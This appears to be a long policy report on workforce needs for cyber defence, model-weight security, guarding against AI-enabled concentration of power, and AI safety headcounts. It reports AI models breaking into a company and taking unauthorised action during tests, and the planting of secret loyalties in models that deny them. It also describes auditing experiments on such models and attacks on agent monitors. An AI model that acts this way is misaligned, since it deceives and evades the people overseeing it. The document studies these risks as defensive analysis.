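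Next, a developer writes the patch, which requires knowing the library well enough to remove the cause without breaking products that depend on it. AI can draft patches too. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, an August 2026 report by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies, describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which seven finalist teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source code. The maintainer still has to review the draft, test it and take responsibility for releasing it. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about two weeks on average to patch, according to Anthropic's figures in Askayo. If that average covers only flaws already fixed, it leaves out the slowest cases.

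The patch doesn't protect the hospital until a system administrator installs it. The administrator first has to find the library inside a product the hospital bought from another company. They then have to test the patch on a spare machine, find a time when doctors can do without the system, and plan how to reverse the change if it fails. AI tools can help find affected machines, but they can't decide when a radiology department can stop work. The median time to install patches fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, among the organisations Verizon studies for its yearly report on data breaches, according to SecurityWeek. Adding the two weeks it takes to write a patch brings the total to about two months, though the two figures come from different sets of flaws.

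Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of 63 days after a patch was released in 2018, but seven days before in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). Even a hospital that installed every patch on the day of its release would therefore need people to watch for intruders.

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) review alerts from an organisation's computers, and detection engineers write the rules that produce those alerts. Both need to understand networks and operating systems and recognise odd behaviour in logs. AI agents now sort routine alerts and compare them with reports of known attacks, but a person still has to investigate ambiguous cases and check whether the agent has dismissed a real attack. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days in 2025, up from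 11, according to Endigest's automated summary of Mandiant's report. The summary also reports that the time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment, fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. An analyst can't step in that quickly, so software has to block the most obvious intrusions automatically, and people have to decide in advance what it may shut down.

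If the attack succeeds, incident responders disconnect the affected machines, forensic analysts trace what the intruder touched, and infrastructure engineers rebuild systems from backups. AI can search the logs and suggest an order of events. The hospital's managers must decide whether to turn ambulances away, and its lawyers must decide what to tell patients. Ransomware gangs increasingly attack the backups as well, so victims must choose between paying the ransom and rebuilding, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. Rebuilding needs many people at the same time, and staff who have rehearsed it will probably do it faster.

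### Has the scarce labour moved from finding to fixing?

Anthropic says progress used to depend on how fast people could find software flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Its figures mostly fit that claim. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97, according to the company's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). They had patched 75 of an estimated 530 serious flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a press report on longform.social.

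Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few of the flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Timing partly explains the low number, because the project had started only in April and patches took two weeks on average, so many recent reports would still have been open. Schneier also denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, that weakens Anthropic's claims for its product but strengthens the case that finding flaws has become easy, since defenders and attackers could do it with several models.

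The same figures suggest that the largest backlog comes before anyone writes a patch. Anthropic had disclosed only about 7% of the 23,019 open-source findings. Someone still had to check and report most of the rest, which takes much the same skill as finding flaws by hand. Vulnerability researchers are therefore still needed, but they spend more of their time judging what AI has found. Careless use of AI adds to the backlog. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security argues in *Security Stagflation* that there are now more reports than there is capacity to handle, and that this has forced some programmes for reporting flaws to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

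The shortage of people to install patches, however, is older than the new models. Verizon's 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, ending months before Mythos Preview appeared, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In that period, exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Verizon's researchers attributed this more to organisations falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

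By a rough calculation, organisations had little spare capacity to patch known flaws. According to SecurityWeek, they patched 38% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2024 and 26% in 2025, when the median organisation had 50% more of them to patch. At those rates, an organisation with 100 such flaws in 2024 and 150 in 2025 would have fixed 38 the first year and 39 the second, leaving nearly all the extra flaws open.

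Anthropic's claim is therefore right about finding and checking flaws in widely used software and writing patches for them, but installing patches was already a bottleneck. Releasing patches faster could make the problem worse, since each one adds to administrators' work and attackers can study it to learn what it fixes. Hiring more administrators would help only some organisations. A hospital that can't switch off its scanning system, for example, still couldn't patch it any sooner.

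### Corporate security staff

The work described so far belongs to three workforces that people often treat as one. The largest is security staff at ordinary companies such as banks, retailers and software firms, who are the subject of most of the AI Workforce Consortium's report. The consortium, hosted by Cisco, has eleven members, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Accenture. Several members sell AI systems, security products or training, so they stand to gain if employers conclude that their companies need more of these.

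The consortium's best evidence comes from job advertisements in the G7 countries. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 28.5% of advertisements for cybersecurity jobs listed AI skills, twice the share a year earlier. Among advertisements for jobs involving AI agents, 55% listed automation in the programming language Python, 46% skill in giving models instructions and background information, and 42% the ability to secure AI models. Advertisements show what employers want, which may differ from what staff do. But the work also seems to be changing. In a 2026 survey by the professional body ISC2, 63% of respondents said they were spending more time checking AI output than a year before, according to NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026).

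The consortium describes how this changes the job of a SOC analyst. Analysts used to write searches, collect data from several tools and work through a standard list of checks. In the newer version of the job, the analyst sets limits on what an AI agent may do, checks its conclusions and takes over when it gets stuck. The analyst still needs the old skills, because someone who can't read a recording of network traffic can't tell whether the agent has misread it. The consortium also identifies a new job, the AI forensics expert, who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm. It found only 197 relevant job advertisements in a year.

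Beginners used to learn judgment by sorting routine alerts, and AI now does much of that sorting. Cisco reports that advertisements with senior job titles grew 65% in a year, against 5.9% for those with junior titles. These growth rates are weak evidence of how many beginners employers hire, because only 0.7% of cybersecurity advertisements have junior titles and 6.7% have senior ones, while the other 92.6% have neither. The consortium suggests that new staff spend time doing basic tasks by hand, much as airline pilots still practise engine failures in simulators. The comparison is reasonable, but the consortium offers no test of the idea.

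Cisco's survey of 8,000 security leaders should also be read with caution, because Cisco sells AI-powered defence and is publicising the results. When asked to choose up to three priorities for investment, 36% of the leaders picked AI-powered defence and 25% picked people. Similar shares said it was hard to find beginners with experience of AI agents (49%), technical knowledge of security (48%) or human skills such as communication (45%). A training course that taught only AI tools would not address the shortages of technical knowledge and human skills.

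### Hospitals, utilities and open-source software

The second workforce defends hospitals, water and power companies, and open-source software on small budgets. An attack on one of these targets can do damage far out of proportion to the size of its security team. For instance, a flaw in a popular open-source library can expose thousands of organisations. Yet a small utility may have one employee who looks after all its computers, and a library may depend on someone who maintains it in their spare time.

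Hospitals and utilities mostly need people who can do basic security work reliably. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access control, careful configuration and thorough logs, and pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for protection against common online attacks. Staff can do this work without a doctorate or years in an intelligence agency, but they need enough paid time to do it every week.

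Utilities also need rarer specialists who understand both network security and the physical processes that their computers control. These computers, known as operational technology, open valves and run pumps. They often stay in service for decades, and a badly timed update can cut off the supply. A corporate analyst who shuts down a suspicious machine, which might be good practice in an office, could stop a town's water. The US government has added a separate role for operational technology cybersecurity engineers to its catalogue of cyber jobs, according to NICE, the programme that runs the catalogue.

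Open-source maintainers need a different kind of help. Anthropic's 1,596 reports went to 281 projects, almost six each on average, adding to the maintainers' other work. Newcomers can't relieve them straight away, because judging a patch depends on knowing the code and its history. Paying existing maintainers for their time, or lending them experienced engineers for a year, would probably help more. Those who find flaws can also help by checking each one and attaching a tested patch to the report.

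In all these cases, the talent gap is partly a shortage of funded posts, so training more people for corporate security may not help much. Graduates can go to whichever employer pays most, which will seldom be a small water company. Several utilities could share one engineer, but somebody would have to organise and fund the arrangement.

### Specialists who protect AI models

The third workforce protects AI companies' own models and computers. The most valuable thing it guards is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the company's safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

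| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Main skills it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary IT administration |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Corporate security, including patching, access control and monitoring |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Staff vetting, insider-threat investigation, secure design of the systems that run models |
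| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Hardware security, counterintelligence, protection of buildings and supply chains |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated data centres, purpose-built secure hardware, close work with national security agencies |

The last column summarises the skills implied by RAND's recommendations, which are mostly technical and organisational measures. For level 4, RAND envisages an attack by about 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million, and for level 5, one by about 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. A company can reach level 2 with good corporate security staff, but it can't reach level 5 by hiring more of the same people.

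At the higher levels, a company has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them, and assume some of those employees may work for a foreign government. It also needs engineers who can limit how quickly data leaves a building. If the only outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy a one-terabyte file, which gives the defenders time to notice. Designing such a connection without making the model useless takes knowledge of both data-centre hardware and the way researchers run models. Counterintelligence officers rarely have that knowledge, and few machine-learning engineers know how a foreign intelligence service recruits an insider, so the work probably needs a mixed team, as tests of biological risk do.

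RAND wrote its security levels with human thieves and spies in mind, but in 2026 AI models themselves became a threat. OpenAI models under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Security staff at AI companies and testing institutes must now also keep models from breaking out of their test environments. They need to be able to build isolated computer systems, monitor what an agent does inside them and stop it quickly.

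Open-weight models limit what this workforce can achieve. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, protecting the weights of one model delays cyber misuse by months rather than years. That delay is still useful if administrators in the other two workforces use it to patch their systems, so the value of the specialists' work depends on them. Strong security matters more if a company builds a model far ahead of anything its rivals have published.

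### AI security in the US catalogue of cyber jobs

The US government's standard description of cyber work is the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, published by NIST. Its basic unit is the work role, a set of tasks someone is responsible for and the knowledge and skills those tasks require. Employers can use the framework to write job descriptions, and colleges can use it to plan courses. The April 2026 version contains more than 2,200 statements of tasks, knowledge and skills, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026). That version added a role for managing supply chain security risks, but none for AI security.

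NIST's NICE Framework treats AI security as a competency area, a body of knowledge that people in many roles might need. The December 2025 version added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements to this area (NIST, *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, 2025). Treating AI security this way makes sense for most corporate staff, who will use AI without specialising in it. It is less helpful to an AI company hiring someone to protect model weights, because the framework has no such role.

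NIST also changed its description of the area. The earlier version, reproduced by CISA, covered securing AI against attack, keeping it "adequately contained", and reducing the threat from AI or users with malicious intent. The new version covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to gain the most benefit with the least risk. It is broader and suits more workers, but it no longer mentions containment, which the incidents of 2026 have made more important. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* says the agency may still update existing roles or create new ones to cover both the security of AI and the use of AI for security.

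US colleges already teach the use of AI for cybersecurity separately from the security of AI systems. By July 2026, ten colleges had official recognition for a programme in using AI for cybersecurity and three for a programme in securing AI, according to a presentation in the NIST webinar. The programme in securing AI has six core units, including deep learning and advanced mathematics, while the other has three. The extra mathematics may put some colleges off, but both programmes are so new that the difference in the number of colleges could reflect which ones applied first.

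## Roles and skills for preventing concentration of power

Unlike security analysts, who protect their employer from outsiders, people who guard against concentration of power often have to check the organisation that employs them or gives them access, such as an AI company, an army or a government department. Their skills are of limited use if that organisation can dismiss them, withhold documents or stop them from publishing.

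### How AI could replace people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson discussed the paper at length on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, which also covers slower ways that power could become concentrated.

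AI would replace workers who can refuse to cooperate, and large organizations and projects have always needed many such workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Leaders have to convince a workforce of that size that the work is at least acceptable.

Even coups carried out by very few soldiers depend on the rest of the army staying out of the way, through fear of bloodshed, political pressure or confusion about what is happening. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Using AI to replace the few soldiers who storm the palace would therefore change much less than using it to replace the thousands who might come to its defence.

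Someone could gain control of that many military AI systems in several ways. An army could train them to obey the head of state instead of the law, so that whoever held the office could order a coup. Someone at an AI company, or a foreign agent, could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to behave as intended but serves one person or group. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An attacker with much better cyber tools than anyone else could also take over or disable many systems at once.

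The evidence for this risk is thin. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so the argument depends on AI breaking that pattern. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours described these in 2025 as very basic and easy to detect. It also cited a Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030, though one such weapon would be much less than an automated army.

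### The gradual route

Power could also concentrate without a coup or anyone planning it. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because such citizens work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would depend on those companies instead of their citizens. Elections could continue, but they might be too slow to influence a fast-changing economy, and strikes would achieve little.

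About half of world economic output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI replaced workers, its owners could collect much of that money. In the extreme case, one company or country would become richer than everyone else combined. 80,000 Hours calls this extreme case speculative, because the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading and give up some of the gains from trade.

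People who rely on AI for news and advice might not notice any of this. The AI's answers could favour the company that built it, either by design or because nobody checked how training had skewed them. Experts consulted by 80,000 Hours disagree about whether sudden seizures of power, economic dependence or this loss of understanding matters most. Power could also stay spread out, for example if several companies remain level with one another or voters insist on sharing the gains.

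### From routes to jobs

80,000 Hours lists projects rather than jobs, but most of the projects call for an occupation that already exists. The employers below already do the most similar work.

| Route | Occupation | Main skills | Present employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalties | Auditors and evaluators of AI models | Machine learning, experimental design, investigation | AISI, nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, AI companies |
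| Secret loyalties and hacking | Security staff who limit insider access | Access control, protection of training data, insider investigations | AI companies, defence contractors |
| Military AI that obeys one leader | Lawyers who draft rules on government and military use | Military, constitutional and procurement law | Defence ministries, universities, the Institute for Law & AI |
| Misuse of AI by a government | Legislative staff and inspectors | Public audit, contracts, handling of classified material | Parliamentary committees, national audit offices |
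| Economic dependence | Competition economists | Market analysis, economic modelling | Competition authorities, consultancies, universities |
| Secrecy and misleading information | Investigative journalists | Finding and protecting sources, reading technical documents | News organisations |
| Secrecy and misleading information | Supporters of whistleblowers | Employment law, secure communication | Law firms, nonprofits, trade unions |

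If a defence ministry buys an AI system to direct its drones, its lawyers have to write a contract that settles who can change the system's instructions, which orders it will refuse and who may read its logs. They need to know enough about machine learning to tell which of these terms the company can meet. Some researchers want to train AI to follow the law, and they would also need lawyers' help, because an instruction to obey the law doesn't specify what a drone should do when a president and a court disagree.

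Security staff at the company have to stop anyone from tampering with the model before delivery. They can require two people to approve each change to the training data, record who made it, and check that the delivered model is the one the evaluators tested. But the person tampering could be the chief executive. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove inconvenient safeguards, so a head of security who reports only to the chief executive would struggle to stop the tampering.

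Legislative staff and inspectors check what the ministry bought, who tested the system and whether officers use it for the stated purpose. The ministry will probably classify much of this, so staff and inspectors need security clearances and a legal right to demand documents. 80,000 Hours suggests giving legislatures and auditors access to the most capable AI when a public release would be unsafe, so that the executive is not its only user. Policy fellowships can bring AI specialists into these offices, but someone who already knows how to audit a defence contract may need less retraining.

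80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario from the early 2030s in which a president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. A government council, whose AI all runs on that company's technology, produces economic models that forecast collapse if the merger is blocked, and the president's proposal fails. A competition authority could challenge such a forecast only if it employed competition economists who could build an independent one.

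Journalists and people who support whistleblowers help outsiders learn what companies and governments keep private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October 2026. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. To report such a dispute, a journalist needs sources who trust them and enough technical knowledge to recognise which contract terms matter.

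OpenAI has also dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An employee who wants to share information with outside evaluators needs advice first. A lawyer can explain what the contract forbids and what the law protects regardless, and a security specialist can help the employee communicate safely.

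### What outside evaluators do

Outside evaluators test a developer's AI models for it without being its employees, while auditors check whether the developer's claims are true. The same people often do both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

Recent work by the nonprofit METR, one of the best-known evaluators, shows what the job involves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. After an incident, METR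 proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

Much of the work resembles refereeing a scientific paper. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and a revised version three weeks later. In May, METR (2026) examined the section of another Anthropic report that dealt with AI doing AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about the use of Anthropic's models had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Finding those faults required knowledge of statistics and survey design more than skill in hacking.

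Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover the organization's relations with AI companies, its funding and its access to unreleased models. An evaluator could lose its access if a staff member made a careless remark to a friend at a rival AI company.

### Looking for a secret loyalty

Tests for secret loyalties are still unreliable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

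The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many different openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. This can reveal what a model has learned to hide when answering as an assistant. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools of this kind.

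Results were much better on easy cases than on hard ones, which the average doesn't show. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Most of the benefit disappeared for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training against confession. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably choose the training method that is harder to detect.

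The AI agent failed even with some tools that turned up the right evidence, because it did not use the tool enough, could not separate the evidence from noise or drew the wrong conclusion. Judgment may therefore be as scarce as good tools, although the experiment did not test human investigators. 80,000 Hours expects that access to the training data could make it much easier for auditors to detect a model's hidden loyalty, but warns that they might not get that access.

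### Why independence, access and skill rarely go together

People usually learn to evaluate advanced AI by working at AI companies or alongside their staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It takes no payment from AI companies but gets some free use of their models, which it says gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

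A large consultancy may have fewer personal ties to an AI company but more business with it to protect. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

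Even skilled, independent evaluators depend on companies for access. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Hiring more biologists might have helped it do more in those four days, but would not have extended its access.

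Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer evaluators have less favourable terms, and SecureBio, for example, still needs approval to publish.

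Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An important difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't remove them.

Measures to protect trade secrets could make skilled evaluators scarcer. METR's team at Anthropic already works separately from colleagues on other projects with the company. Reuters reported that one idea raised in talks with evaluators was to bar anyone embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, four companies that each wanted a team of six would need 24 people, even if their busiest periods fell in different months. NPR quotes an estimate of only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and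 new promises of outside review are adding to demand for their staff.

Calls for more evaluators predate these promises. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence called for a talent pipeline that included lawyers and auditors as well as AI specialists. She also wanted legal protection for outside evaluators, which would help those testing models without a company's invitation.

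### How many people work on the problem

80,000 Hours knew in 2025 of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk of extreme, AI-driven concentration of power, and even fewer doing so full-time. Organisations that had done research or shown interest included Forethought, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Institute for Law & AI and the Future of Life Institute. 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, although private funders had more money available.

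This estimate is an informed impression rather than a census, but even its upper end is below the estimated 160 people working on biological threats to humanity's survival. The estimate leaves out the many judges, competition officials, journalists and election monitors who oppose ordinary concentrations of power, and most evaluators, whose tests for misbehaving AI could also reveal a secret loyalty. A better measure of the talent gap would be the number of people in those established jobs who understand AI well enough to use their existing powers over it, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

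### More research first, or AI knowledge in institutions now?

80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of concentrated power in mind in their present work rather than tackle it directly. It says the field has few jobs and no interventions it would confidently recommend to many people. Careless work could also do harm. A detailed account of how to seize power might give someone the idea, and talk of rivals' plans might persuade leaders to act first. Newcomers therefore need discretion and good judgment, which are hard to teach in a short course.

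People in the field also disagree about whom to guard against. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar writes that some people mostly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state, and she presents her own account as an interim overview. Whom to hire depends on which threat seems greatest. Government inspectors are a good defence against a company's chief executive, but they may answer to the head of state. Someone most worried about economic dependence would hire economists before auditors or inspectors.

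BlueDot Impact's 2025 plan calls for "an entire defensive workforce" that goes well beyond AI safety researchers. Waiting to build this workforce is risky because governments are already buying AI, and officials may sign contracts they don't understand.

The case for acting now is stronger for existing jobs than for new specialist ones. A parliamentary auditor can ask who can alter a military AI system without first knowing whether a general, a president or a chief executive is the greatest danger. An auditor who specialises in secret loyalties needs working methods, which *AuditBench* suggests researchers have not yet developed. Auditors also need standards to audit against, and *Frontier AI Auditing* stresses that these must be meaningful and come with strong incentives to comply. It would make sense to teach existing lawyers, inspectors and economists about AI now, and to direct most newcomers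 who want to specialise into research.

### When defences against misuse concentrate power

Defending against pandemics and cyber attacks can make concentration of power worse. As 80,000 Hours points out, restricting the most capable models to a few companies and officials makes them harder for criminals to misuse, but it also gives those companies and officials an advantage over everyone else.

Stronger security at AI companies slows the spread of AI, which concentrates power somewhat, but it also makes it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty in a model. 80,000 Hours expects the second effect to be larger. That seems plausible if the security team can also stop the company's leaders from planting one, but much less plausible if the team works only for them.

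One remedy is to divide control. Contracts could limit what a company and a government can each do alone, legislators and auditors could have their own access to the best models, and companies could build data centres in several democracies. But each extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak, and high-security plans for protecting a model's weights call for giving fewer people access. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is more likely than a coup could reasonably accept more central control.

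The same problem arises with evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to them, and he wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it should be. Such laws would give evaluators more bargaining power against companies. But if the government that passed them chose and paid the evaluators, they would find it harder to criticise the AI that the government uses.

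## What counts of people and job advertisements show

The headcounts for biosecurity (about 160 people) and for concentration of power (a few dozen) are estimates that outsiders can't easily check. AI safety has a better source, a published list of organisations with an estimated number of staff for each, although people who use the list still disagree about who belongs on it.

### How many people work on AI safety

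*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. Its estimate for 2022 was about 400, including 300 in technical research.

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites, LinkedIn pages and published work to make what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's FTEs. The revised version lists 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs, and 49 others with 500. AISI is the largest employer, with 50 technical and 25 other staff. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs.

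Readers mainly objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out university researchers who work on safety but don't use the label, as well as many people at Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed that he was using this count as a proxy for the number of people working on AI safety. In an earlier comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had said he suspected that academia was growing faster than the new organisations. His count also includes some people it shouldn't. He listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

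The figures for AI companies also look low. McAleese listed 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but one reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. He included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on understanding how models work internally, and accepted that he might have missed recent growth.

One reader suggested that McAleese's 2025 count is an undercount of 50–100%, but that estimate is probably too high. The reader noted that McAleese's 2022 version put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, while the 2025 version puts it at more than 100. If each new version finds people the last one missed, the current one probably misses some too. But McAleese had also changed his model. The old one assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one gives each organisation its present size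 from the year it began, which inflates the early figures.

The same assumption affects the growth rate. In McAleese's fitted models, technical staff grow by 21% a year and other staff by about 30%, but these rates are too low because the models count today's staff in earlier years. The rise from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 works out at 40% a year, which is probably too high because the 2025 count included organisations that the 2022 count had missed.

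### Why BlueDot's figure is higher

BlueDot did not explain how it reached its figure of about 2,000 for late 2025. A wider definition could explain why the figure is higher than McAleese's total. If the technical researchers McAleese missed amounted to 50% to 100% of those he counted, his total would rise to between 1,400 and 1,700.

Security staff could make up much of the remainder. Only 21 of McAleese's technical FTEs are at organisations he classes as working on AI security, and he leaves out the corporate teams that protect AI companies' models. BlueDot's layers of defence include cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, so BlueDot may have counted some of these people, but readers cannot check this without a list of organisations.

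There is no reliable count for 2026. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, includes one in a list of information that somebody should publish. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a range of 1,100 to a few thousand people, which is too wide to show whether the field has grown since McAleese's count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta add up to 110, so her comparison works for the companies' safety teams on his narrow definition, but not for his whole field, which would need several planes.

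If McAleese's fitted growth rates held for another year, his total would have reached about 1,400 by September 2026. At 40% growth, it would have reached about 1,500. Both figures are projections and can't replace an actual count.

### Grantmakers

Grantmakers find projects and recommend which ones a foundation should fund. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Zurek. He made the estimate in about 20 minutes in March 2026 and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90.

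By McAleese's 2025 total, that is one grantmaker for every 18 to 37 people in the field. A grantmaker who approves a few large grants can support hundreds of people, so the ratio doesn't prove a shortage. Hazell's stronger evidence is that funders pass up promising opportunities because their staff have no time to examine them.

Some funders have grown quickly. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. But another funder extended its deadline because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A headcount of 30 to 60 doesn't show whether employers had hundreds of good applicants or none.

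### Counts of established occupations

The cyber workforce is thousands of times larger. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) estimates it at 4.97 million people worldwide, with a range of 4.4 million to 5.5 million. The figure comes from CyberSeek, a joint project of the labour-market data company Lightcast, NIST's NICE programme and CompTIA, which sells IT training and certificates. It includes IT staff who have significant security duties alongside other work, so a hospital network administrator might count even if she spends most of her week on other tasks.

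ISC2, the cybersecurity professional body, used to publish an estimate of how many more cyber workers the world needed. It dropped the estimate from its December 2025 study because it had concluded that a shortage of skills was now a bigger risk than a shortage of people, according to *｢サイバーセキュリティ人材調査｣*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. The change matters because a single worldwide figure had made it easy to argue for training more people without asking what they would be able to do.

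Occupational statistics are less useful for pandemic defence. They count epidemiologists who study heart disease together with those who investigate outbreaks, though only the latter can join an outbreak team without retraining. Biosafety officers are even harder to count, because their employers may call them safety specialists, laboratory managers or biologists. Counting either group usefully would require asking people what they do, for example whether they have investigated an outbreak in the past five years.

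### The target of 100,000

BlueDot says the number of people working full-time on AI safety must reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". Starting from 2,000, the field would have to grow fiftyfold. It would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year for five years if the deadline is the end of 2030, or by about 2.7 every year if it is the beginning of 2030. McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply that the field grew by a factor of 1.4 a year.

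| End of year | Growth needed to reach 100,000 | Growth at 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 4,400 | 2,800 |
| 2027 | 9,600 | 3,900 |
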